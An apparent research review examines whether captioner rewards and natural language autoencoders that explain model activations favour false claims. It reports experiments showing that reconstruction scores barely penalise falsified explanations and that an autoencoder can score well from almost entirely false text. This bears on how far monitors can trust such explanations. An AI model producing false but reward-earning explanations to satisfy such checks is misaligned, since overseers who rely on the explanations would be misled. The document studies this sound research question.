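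Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) found in *Know your audience* that a captioner corrected false details when, with the distractors used, those details reduced its reward. They borrowed a rule from the board game Dixit, in which a player scores by giving a clue that some of the others understand, but not all. The captioner's reward was 1 if the first of two listeners picked the right image and the second didn't, −1 if the reverse, and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, the images showed items of clothing, each in one of eight colours, and the target appeared with three random distractors. The second listener saw everything in grey, so the captioner did best by naming only the colour.

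The speaker soon stopped naming the clothes and started using colour words, but many of these words didn't fit the image, and both listeners became less accurate. Between about 2,500 and 25,000 training steps, the speaker's colour words became more accurate and the first listener's accuracy slowly recovered. Singh and colleagues inferred the improvement in the colour words from their variety, because checking each word against its image was hard when the speaker could call cyan "blue and white".

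A rough calculation shows why the false colours didn't last. Suppose the listener hears only a colour, picks an item of that colour if there is one, and otherwise guesses. With eight equally common colours and three distractors, the right colour leads the listener to the target about 83% of the time, and a wrong colour only 17%, because it often matches a distractor. The listener who sees only grey is right 25% of the time in either case. The average reward is therefore about 0.58 for a true colour and −0.08 for a false one. Even random distractors were enough to penalize false colours here, because the colour was the whole description. If the speaker had also said "jacket", and the other items had been shoes and shirts, a wrong colour would have lowered the reward much less.

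Gaur and colleagues tested harder distractors by training captioners on groups of near-identical images. The effect depended on which captions the captioner had first learned from. The table compares random distractors with groups that grew larger during training. Retrieval here means picking the target out of three similar images.

| First trained on | Distractors | Retrieval | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
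| Ordinary human captions | Random | 59.6% | 96.6 |
| Ordinary human captions | Similar | 67.2% | 84.2 |
| Detailed captions | Random | 62.6% | 26.5 |
| Detailed captions | Similar | 65.2% | 29.7 |

CIDEr penalises length, so detailed captions score on a lower scale and only changes within each pair are meaningful. With ordinary captions, similar distractors moved the captioner further from human descriptions. Gaur and colleagues examined examples from a version in which only the image-processing part learned, and found more hallucinations and more attributes assigned to the wrong object. With detailed captions, retrieval and CIDEr improved together, probably because this captioner could already describe details that were really there, which made invented ones less necessary.

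Gradually enlarging the groups also helped keep CIDEr higher. When Gaur and colleagues used a fixed group size from the start, CIDEr fell to between 24.8 and 26.0, depending on the size.

The detailed captions also contained errors. The researchers made these captions by merging five human captions of each image and adding details from a vision-language model, with instructions to trust the humans wherever the two disagreed. In a sample of 60, seven contained an error, compared with 12 for the model's own descriptions.

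When CIDEr was added back into the reward, the captioner trained on detailed captions improved again, to 67.7% on retrieval and 38.0 on CIDEr. For the one trained on ordinary captions, CIDEr recovered from 84.2 to 92.8, but retrieval fell from 67.2% to 59.6%. Rewarding captions for resembling human ones makes them less distinctive when the human captions leave out the details that set similar images apart.

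### Captions that only a model understands

Even a distinctive caption may not help a person. Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023), in *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, tested this with sets of ten very similar images. Their method needs no training. It builds a caption word by word, and scores each possible next word $o_t$ by

$$L_0(i\mid o_{1:t})^{\lambda}\;S_0(o_t\mid o_{<t},i)^{1-\lambda}.$$

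$L_0$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the target image $i$ given the caption so far, and $S_0$ is the probability that an ordinary captioner would write that word next. The $S_0$ factor is meant to keep the caption fluent and faithful to the image. Its role is similar to that of the truth term in the bird example, but it measures what a captioner would probably write, which isn't always true. A captioner trained on many pictures of cardinals may give "red beak" a high probability whatever the photograph shows.

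Fried and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, emitter-suppressor, which favours words that are likely for the target image and unlikely for the distractors. They used a different vision-language model, ALBEF, as the test listener to check that the captions didn't work only for CLIP. They also asked people to pick the target image from each of 100 sets, with three people per set.

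| Captions | ALBEF correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| Emitter-suppressor, tuned for ALBEF's success | 77.5% | 54.0% |
| Emitter-suppressor, kept more fluent | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Fried and colleagues' method | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Human-written | 74.2% | 81.7% |

ALBEF was equally accurate with the two methods tuned for its success, but people did much better with one than with the other. Making the emitter-suppressor captions more fluent lowered ALBEF's accuracy by four points and raised people's by almost ten. The new method and the more fluent version of the old one differ by only two points, which is too little to mean much with 100 sets. Fried and colleagues didn't check whether the captions were true. Their results show that a captioner can succeed with a second model it wasn't built around and still confuse people, so replacing one model listener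 with another is a weak safeguard.

### Current rewards

Captioners are now much more capable than the ones in these experiments, but developers still use similar rewards. *Re3Cap* (2026) compares several, including one based on CLIP's similarity score and one that rewards captions for retrieving images similar to the original. It scores the captions' objects, attributes and relations separately, which should expose a wrong colour more clearly than CIDEr does.

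*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) notes that asking models for more detail can increase hallucination. It proposes training the captioner's internal representation of an image to match the output of a fixed model that already captures visual similarity, without a listener that reads captions. This objective doesn't evaluate the captioner's words, so it doesn't reward false but distinctive phrases, and the accuracy of the captions has to come from the rest of the captioner's training.

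## Do explanations of a model's activations become less true as training proceeds?

Nobody can read an activation directly, so researchers who study natural language autoencoders check the explanations against the text the model was processing. A claim that the text mentions a king, for example, is false if the text doesn't mention one. This check can't test claims about what the model was thinking. Researchers who have repeated it at each stage of training disagree about whether the explanations become more or less true.

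### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make three copies of one language model. The first copy stays fixed and supplies the activations, the second becomes the verbalizer, and the third becomes the reconstructor. Training then goes as follows:

1. The fixed copy reads a snippet of text that breaks off at a random point. The researchers record its activation at the last token (a word or part of a word), at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
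2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the same snippet and writes a few short paragraphs about the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The final paragraph must describe the last token.
3. The verbalizer practises producing Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor practises producing the activation from Claude's text. This is the supervised warm start.
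4. The verbalizer now writes its own texts about new activations. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and the squared distance between this vector and the original is the reconstruction loss.
5. The reconstructor adjusts itself to reduce the loss. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so texts that led to a smaller loss become more likely and the others less likely.

The last two steps repeat until training ends.

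The warm start is necessary because a fresh copy of the model has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense about it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. But the warm start also teaches the verbalizer to guess, because Claude writes its paragraphs without seeing the activation and can only guess what a model reading the snippet might represent internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude are leading, and that this introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

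A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the probabilities the verbalizer gives to possible next tokens with the ones it gave after the warm start. Leaving aside a logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply to the loss, the verbalizer tries to maximise

$$-\|h-\hat h\|^2-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far those probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a $\beta$ of 0.01.

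This penalty helps keep the text readable but does little to keep it true. Suppose the verbalizer has written "the text mentions King", and after the warm start it considered two names equally likely to follow. The penalty is then the same for writing the wrong name as for writing the right one.

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

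Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders typically have an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Each doubling of the training steps adds roughly the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows over time.

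### No line-up

This reward is related to the captioners' pick-out reward, but it is based on reconstructing one vector and uses no distractors. That difference can change which description earns the highest reward.

Suppose a speaker has to describe a bird's colour on a scale from 0 (yellow) to 1 (red). The target bird is at 0.6 and a distractor is at 0.4. The listener takes "orange" to mean 0.5 and "red" to mean 1. If the listener has to pick the target from the two birds, "orange" doesn't help because it is equally far from both, so the speaker does better with "red", which is false but nearer to the target. If the listener has to reconstruct the target's colour instead, "orange" is better because its squared error is 0.01, compared with 0.16 for "red".

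An exaggeration that helps a listener pick out the target can therefore make a reconstruction less accurate. But this depends on the reconstructor keeping the ordinary meanings of words, and it learns along with the verbalizer, so those meanings could shift. If the verbalizer always wrote "red" for colours near 0.6, the reconstructor would learn to answer 0.6. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their explanations, they found little sign of such private meanings. Evidence from natural language autoencoders therefore applies directly only to rewards for reconstruction. A reward for picking out the target might favour false claims more strongly, or favour different false claims.

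### What the explanations gained

Training makes the explanations more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, and had a grader look for it in the explanations. Scores rose with FVE for all three target models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. A model that could read the whole text would do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing stages of training.

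In one case, the researchers showed that a claim in an explanation reflected something the model was using. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". But the same explanation quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt, which Anthropic uses as its example of an invented detail.

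Bazzani and Mossing provide stronger evidence that explanations can contain information a reader couldn't easily get elsewhere. Their target model, Qwen3-8B, guessed when a piece of old prose was written, the native language of an essay's writer, or the age of a blog's author. Its guesses were better from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself for almost all 32 wordings of the question.

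In Bazzani and Mossing's averages over 12 training runs of 500 steps each, scores on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, some kept rising and others levelled off. Scores for identifying the period of a text, or the method the model used to solve a maths problem, fell even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that as training continues, information that helps reconstruction more may push out information that an auditor would rather have.

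### False claims about what Claude was reading

One of Bazzani and Mossing's examples shows the typical error. The text announces an event held by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The explanation correctly describes an event that promotes Korean language and culture at an American university, but it names Berkeley and Loyola Chicago instead of Cornell.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into claims and check each one against the source text. By this check, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text. When the researchers explained each of the last ten tokens in a text, claims that appeared in several explanations were true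 more often than claims that appeared in only one.

The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly. A flat rate is weak evidence for this, because the reward might remove false claims that make reconstruction worse while adding about as many false details that happen to improve it.

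The checker's verdicts also depend on what it counts as false. In one explanation of a text about Korean historical records, it rejected the claim that the text refers to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the Korean name for the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, the main official record of the Joseon kings) because the text doesn't mention that source. The claim may still have been close to right as a description of what the model's activations represented.

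### Two studies that found a decline

The sharper decline comes from an experiment that varied the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's published code with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. They kept the ordinary warm start for one autoencoder, but for another they told Claude to write only false statements about each snippet. When a snippet was about a workshop on Latin American textiles, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude still almost always quoted the end of the snippet correctly.

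Claude Opus 4.8 then checked explanations of 1,000 new texts at several stages of training. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is true of the model's internal processing.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's texts | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
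| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

With the ordinary warm start, the explanations lost almost two-thirds of their initial accuracy during reinforcement learning. With the false warm start, accuracy rose but stayed below 1%, yet the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as it did with the ordinary one. An autoencoder can therefore have a good FVE even when its explanations are almost entirely false.

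In a follow-up run, the verbalizer learned to try to quote the last 64 tokens the model had read instead of writing summaries. It was bad at this, but after reinforcement learning it reached an FVE of 0.67. Its texts imitated the subject or tone of the originals and often ended on the right word, but most of the details were wrong.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a milder decline in truth alongside a clear gain in information. They repeated the standard training on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then labelled each claim in the explanations as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. Near the end of training, 78% to 84% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. Both this share and the share of each explanation's length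 taken up by such claims had risen by up to 11 percentage points since the warm start.

Lek and colleagues also combine false claims and bad writing in a single index,

$$I(t)=\tfrac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the share of contradicted or unsupported claims, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These figures are weaker evidence about truth than they look. Any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. And most of the rise in the index seems to come from the writing. Defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended at about 1.4 to 1.6, so they roughly doubled or more, while the share of bad claims grew by no more than about a sixth of its starting value.

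To measure how much information the explanations carry, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. One text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice one. A judge who couldn't see either text had to say who lent the book in one of them, once with that text's explanation and once with the other's. If the explanations mention only a loan, the judge does equally well with either. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the judge gives the correct answer in the two cases.

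After the warm start, this measure was between 0.6 and 1.1, so the right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong one did. Within a few hundred training steps, it rose to between 1.2 and 2.4, or roughly three to eleven times. Most of the increase came from the judge doing worse with the wrong explanation, and the rest from it doing better with the right one. Both changes mean that the explanations had become more specific to their own texts, even as a larger share of their claims became false or unsupported.

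### Why the results differ

The studies that found a decline used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude models, which are much more capable. Lek and colleagues also checked the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the share of contradicted or unsupported claims was 93% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A verbalizer begins as a copy of its target model, so a more capable target also means a more capable verbalizer. But these figures describe finished autoencoders, and don't show whether truthfulness declines less during training for larger models. *Some observations about NLA explanations* adds that Anthropic trained its Claude verbalizers with a different, undisclosed reinforcement-learning algorithm, so size may not be the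 only cause of the different results.

Better reconstruction doesn't explain the Claude models' advantage. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder has a lower FVE than the small Qwen one (0.61 versus 0.70), yet far more of its claims are true.

The judges also apply different rules. Lek and colleagues count a claim as a fault if the text doesn't support it, even if the text doesn't contradict it, and they leave out predictions about what comes next. In the experiment with the false warm start, the judge gave partial credit for partly correct claims and none for nonsensical ones. Giving no credit for nonsense could account for some of the fall from 21% to 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Lek and colleagues both found that writing gets worse during training, and a claim too garbled to understand would count as false even if the verbalizer hadn't invented anything.

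Results vary even for a single model. In Lek and colleagues' own run on Qwen2.5-7B, about 16% of claims had support at the end of training, compared with about 7% for Anthropic's released version. In the warm-start experiment, 7.6% were plausible. Lek and colleagues used a Qwen model rather than Claude to write their warm-start texts, which may partly explain the difference.

Overall accuracy could fall because explanations make more detailed claims, even if neither thematic nor detailed claims become less reliable. Suppose 64% of thematic claims and 24% of detailed claims are true throughout training. If half of the claims are thematic at first, 44% of all claims are true. If only a fifth are thematic at the end, the figure is 32%. Lek and colleagues' results for paired texts suggest that explanations do become more specific. The reverse also seems to happen. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised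 false claims throughout training, the explanations became vaguer. Researchers would have to report accuracy separately for themes and details at each stage to show how much of the decline comes from the shift towards detail.

The timing of measurements may also matter. Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations, including the share of claims about the text that are correct, improved in the first 100 steps. If accuracy rises early and falls later, studies that measure at different points could reach opposite conclusions. But the early rise doesn't fit the other results well, and differences between the models, warm starts and judges could also explain the disagreement.

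For small open models, there is good evidence that the share of true claims tends to fall over a full training run, though how much is uncertain. For Claude models, the share appears to stay about the same. None of these studies found that better reconstruction steadily made explanations more truthful.

### Do the false claims help?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims the reward depends on by deleting single claims from explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is a poor guide to whether any particular claim is true.

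The first result counts against the idea that this reward generally favors false claims over true ones. The second suggests that some false claims do help. But deleting a false claim only tests whether it helps more than no claim, not whether it helps more than a true one would. Suppose a text is about the Korean king Jungjong, and the explanation contains the false claim that it mentions King Sejong, who also ruled Joseon. Deleting the claim removes the wrong name, but it also removes the correct information that the text is about a Joseon king. The reconstruction may get worse only because that correct information is gone.

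*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, by Hiskias Dingeto, describes a test that comes closer to separating the two. Dingeto took Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced specific claims in its explanations with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control with topics that the activations were known to contain, the method detected only 28% of them. Even so, most wrong details seem to bring the verbalizer little or no penalty.

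Dingeto's explanation is that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation, not the text, so if the king's name left little trace in the activation, "Sejong" and "Jungjong" will lead to almost the same vector. The verbalizer then can't determine which name is right, and the reward doesn't penalise the wrong one. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a similar method that Slava Chalnev developed independently, also notes that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

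The reconstructor can also compensate for the verbalizer's bad guesses in a way that a human reader can't. As Lek and colleagues show, the reconstructor's best output for a text is a vector that points in the average direction of all the activations that produce that text. If the verbalizer writes "Sejong" for many different Joseon kings, the reconstructor learns to treat the name as a sign of some Joseon king, while a person reading the same text will think of Sejong.

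If false details contribute so little, training might be expected to replace them with something more useful. It can remove useless text. In another version of the warm-start experiment, the researchers ended each of Claude's texts with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps. When they instead had Claude work its love of Carthage into the descriptions, only 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. The verbalizer had at most 150 tokens, so every word about Carthage took up space that could have helped the reconstructor.

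False details are different because they vary with the text and usually fit its general subject, so they may help enough for training to keep them. But false claims can also remain without being useful, because much of an ordinary explanation adds little to FVE. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which a small length penalty cut explanations by about 40% and lowered FVE by only 0.015.

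Reconstruction may depend mostly on a small part of the explanation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a test on the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder, whose explanations nearly always have three paragraphs. Deleting the final paragraph, which describes the last token, damaged reconstruction much more than deleting the other two together. Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor could reach an FVE of 0.64 from just the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation. A verbalizer that describes the end of the source text correctly can therefore get much of the available reward even if it invents much of the rest of its explanation.

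This could explain how the autoencoder with the false warm start did so well. Claude had quoted the endings correctly even when told to lie, so the verbalizer learned to quote them correctly too. Correcting its other claims would then have raised the reward little. Also, reinforcement learning can strengthen only claims that the verbalizer sometimes writes, and after that warm start it almost never wrote true ones. The penalty for leaving the initial style would have limited change further.

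Alternatively, the reconstructor may rely heavily on the false claims. Claude may have invented different kinds of falsehood for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor may have learned the pattern. A false claim would then be useful evidence about the activation, even though it would mislead a person. Dingeto's experiments with artificial texts show that a reconstructor can come to depend on false wording. To distinguish the two possibilities, one could take pairs of texts with the same last words and swap everything in their explanations except the final paragraph. The reconstruction would become much worse if the false claims had been helping, but would hardly change if the reconstructor relied mainly on the endings.

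## Does an explanation that identifies its activation also separate true claims from false ones?

The false warm start experiment in Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from explanations that are almost entirely false. Šekrst and Geld argue that such cases arise because reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly.

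### The argument from identification

The argument has four steps:

1. To succeed, a text has to give the reconstructor enough information to work out which activation it is about.
2. A text can give this information and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.
3. The score depends only on how close the reconstruction comes to the original activation. If a true text and a false one lead to equally close reconstructions, they score the same.
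4. A high score is therefore evidence that a text identifies its activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

Šekrst and Geld compare identifying an activation from its explanation to a police line-up. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person, but that doesn't establish what the person did on the night of the crime.

The argument for step 2 divides explanations into clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterize it. In the example about softening bad news, the trigger words identify the activation and the supposed decision characterizes it. The second clause doesn't improve the reconstruction in that example, but the argument would hold even if it did, because a false clause that brought the reconstruction equally close to the original would earn the same credit.

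Replacing a feature inside a model can reveal whether researchers have characterized it wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, the swap would probably have failed.

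Step 3 is hard to dispute because it follows from the reward formula. How much step 2 matters is an empirical question. If true texts nearly always led to better reconstructions than false ones, the score would be useful evidence of truth even though it doesn't measure truth directly. The claim-deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to support this, since deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones.

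Šekrst and Geld reply that the deleted claims were all about the input text, so the test included no characterizing clauses. They also note that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. They would expect this if the score rewarded closeness to the text's subject. True claims would then do best because they are usually closest. This seems right, but it implies that the score favours true claims about the input on average, even if it is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

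### Steering with edited explanations

Experiments that change a model's behaviour by editing explanations are a more serious challenge. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. If the explanation were wrong about the planned rhyme, it would be hard to see why the edit worked.

In this method, called steering, the researchers rescale the difference $\Delta$ between the reconstructions of the edited and original texts before adding it to the activation $h$:

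$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation.

The rhyme result might have occurred because a vector derived from text about mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the edit didn't contain the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions in the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula and nearly always gave an even one with it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of an activation at the end of the formula. Steering with the difference between the original and edited versions made odd numbers more common, and worked better than steering with a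 random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model that often interrupts its work on a maths problem with "Wait" and checks an earlier step. Vitenko took 200 correct solutions and chose two paragraph breaks in each, one just before a "Wait" and one before an ordinary paragraph. The explanations of the activations at these breaks end with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one of doubt or one of continued work, steered the model once with the difference, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

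| Added to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continued work | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Doubt was already near its maximum at breaks before "Wait" and rare at other breaks, so each edit could change it substantially at only one kind of break. At those breaks, the edit moved the model in the direction its text described, and by much more than a random vector did.

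Šekrst and Geld accept that edits can change a model's behaviour. They argue that "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, which shows that the word designates a state. The researchers established what that state does separately, by steering the model and seeing what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score. A word that led to the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well. In the reward experiment, the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state would then influence the choice of number, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

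When researchers steer a model, they add only the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited explanations, so whatever appears in both texts largely cancels out, including any false claims. Both versions of the rabbit explanation contain the invented line about a white jacket, and both versions of one of Vitenko's explanations quote a sentence that the model never wrote. Successful steering can therefore support only the part of an explanation that the researchers changed.

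Even for that part, steering mainly shows that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a vector that makes the model write about mice. That might happen even if the verbalizer was wrong about the rabbit. Vitenko acknowledges a similar gap, having edited explanations of real activations but not generic hand-written texts. The claim about the rabbit has further support, because the model wrote "rabbit" when it wasn't steered.

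### A game of rebuilding and a game of choosing

Denamganaï models the distinction between identifying and describing as two games. In the training game, the goal is to rebuild the activation from the explanation. In the oversight game, a human monitor reads the explanation without seeing the activation and has to decide which of several accounts of the activation is true. The verbalizer doesn't see these accounts in advance, so it can't word its explanation to exclude the false ones.

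To define a true account, Denamganaï uses a relation between the set of activations $\mathcal H$ and the set of accounts $\mathcal A$:

$$R\subseteq\mathcal H\times\mathcal A,\qquad (h,c)\in R\ \text{ when account } c \text{ is true of activation } h.$$

The relation between accounts and activations is many-to-many. If a user asks a chatbot how to register a trademark, "the user asks about trademarks" and "the user asks about law" are both true of the resulting activation. "The user asks about law" is also true of activations from thousands of other conversations. Denamganaï prefers a relation to a probability distribution over accounts because a distribution would not clearly distinguish cases where several accounts are true together from cases where only one is true and nobody knows which.

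Under this definition, where an explanation came from is separate from whether it is true. "The user asks about law" may come from an explanation of some other conversation and still be true of this one, while an explanation of this conversation may contain false claims. Matching explanations to their own activations therefore shows only where they came from. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports that its explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

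A monitor often has to judge whether a single claim is true. That is the same as choosing between the claim and its negation, because exactly one of them is true. Denamganaï can therefore study oversight through choices between pairs of accounts.

### The line-up experiment

Denamganaï tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 real chatbot conversations, taking one activation from near the end of each. The reconstructor acted as the listener and turned each of the verbalizer's explanations into a vector. Each explanation's score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the real activation. This listener has an advantage over a person because it has access to the activation and trained together with the verbalizer.

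The "true" account in each line-up was the verbalizer's own explanation. Its competitors were of three kinds:

| Competing account | How often the original explanation scored higher |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same explanation with one claim falsified | 60.2% |
| Same explanation with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

Another model made the falsified versions by changing one, two or four claims in each explanation and leaving 96% to 98% of the text the same. Denamganaï counted a changed claim as false if its new content didn't occur in the conversation. Some rewrites kept the meaning, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so the analysis included only those that a judge model confirmed had changed it. Only about half of the one-claim rewrites passed this check.

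The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Falsifying more claims made little difference, with results between 56.4% and 64.4% across the three versions.

The mechanical swaps replaced a word in one of six ways, none of which guaranteed a false claim, and the listener did no better than chance against them. It did slightly better against real falsehoods, so it may be weakly sensitive to truth. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than clumsy swaps.

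The listener could still use the explanations after the edits. When it had to match an explanation to one of the 40 activations, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the originals and 94.9% with the falsified versions. A further test with reworded explanations suggests that a private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the result either.

### "Trademark" and "copyright"

One explanation made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. The falsified version changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left everything else alone. Denamganaï reports how such changes affect the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, averaged over conversations:

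| Change to the explanation | Increase in the angle |
|---|---|
| One claim falsified | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, no claim changed | 1.78° |
| Explanation of a different conversation | 23.86° |

In the trademark example, the paraphrase changed four words and kept all nine claims. On average, the listener penalizes a slightly reworded true account about 30 times as much as a false account that keeps almost all the original wording.

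Replacing one token does move the reconstruction a little, by about 1.6 degrees. But the reconstruction is already 22 degrees from the real activation, and the movement is almost at right angles to that existing error. The effect is like standing 22 kilometres due north of a town and walking 1.6 kilometres east. The distance to the town becomes

$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06,$$

an increase of only 0.06. Walking straight away from the town would have added the full 1.6.

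The reconstruction moves only slightly because the two texts are nearly identical. Denamganaï assumes that the reconstructor responds smoothly to its input, so that the angle between two reconstructions is at most $L\delta$, where $\delta$ is the share of the text that differs and $L$ is a constant. For a one-word lie, $\delta$ is about 0.02. Explanations of different conversations differ in many places, so their reconstructions can be far apart.

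The reconstructor could learn to react sharply to one word, but only if doing so improved its reconstructions. "Trademark" and "copyright" occur in similar legal discussions, so they may lead to similar activations. Denamganaï conjectures that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations as well as possible and still be close to chance at distinguishing true accounts from false ones. The conjecture is unproved, and Denamganaï doubts its strongest version, that nearly every optimal autoencoder would have this fault. Where a claim's truth makes a real difference to the activation, training would reward getting it right.

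An edit can thus steer a model while barely changing the reconstruction score. Steering keeps the direction of $\Delta$ but sets its length separately. In Vitenko's test of single edits, the added vector was a quarter as long as the activation, whereas a turn of 1.6 degrees changes a vector by only about 3% of its length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the activation with the reconstruction of the edited rabbit text, without enlarging the difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change Haiku 3.5's, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

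Even an ideal reconstructor would leave some true information unrewarded, as Lek and colleagues prove. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows it down to east or west. The reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. The lowest loss it can expect is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that lead to the text $z$. East and west average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the expected loss is 2 with or without the explanation. The text has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing for it.

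### How far the line-ups can be trusted

The experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. That is a large assumption, because Lek and colleagues found that the source text supported only about 7% of claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. If a claim was false to begin with, changing it produces a choice between two falsehoods, and even a perfect judge of truth would have to guess. Suppose a share $s$ of the altered claims were originally true. A perfect judge would then prefer the original with probability

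$$s+\frac{1-s}{2},$$

which is 60% if only a fifth of the claims were true. The 60.2% therefore can't show on its own that the listener ignores truth. The angles are better evidence, because they show that such changes hardly affect the score at all.

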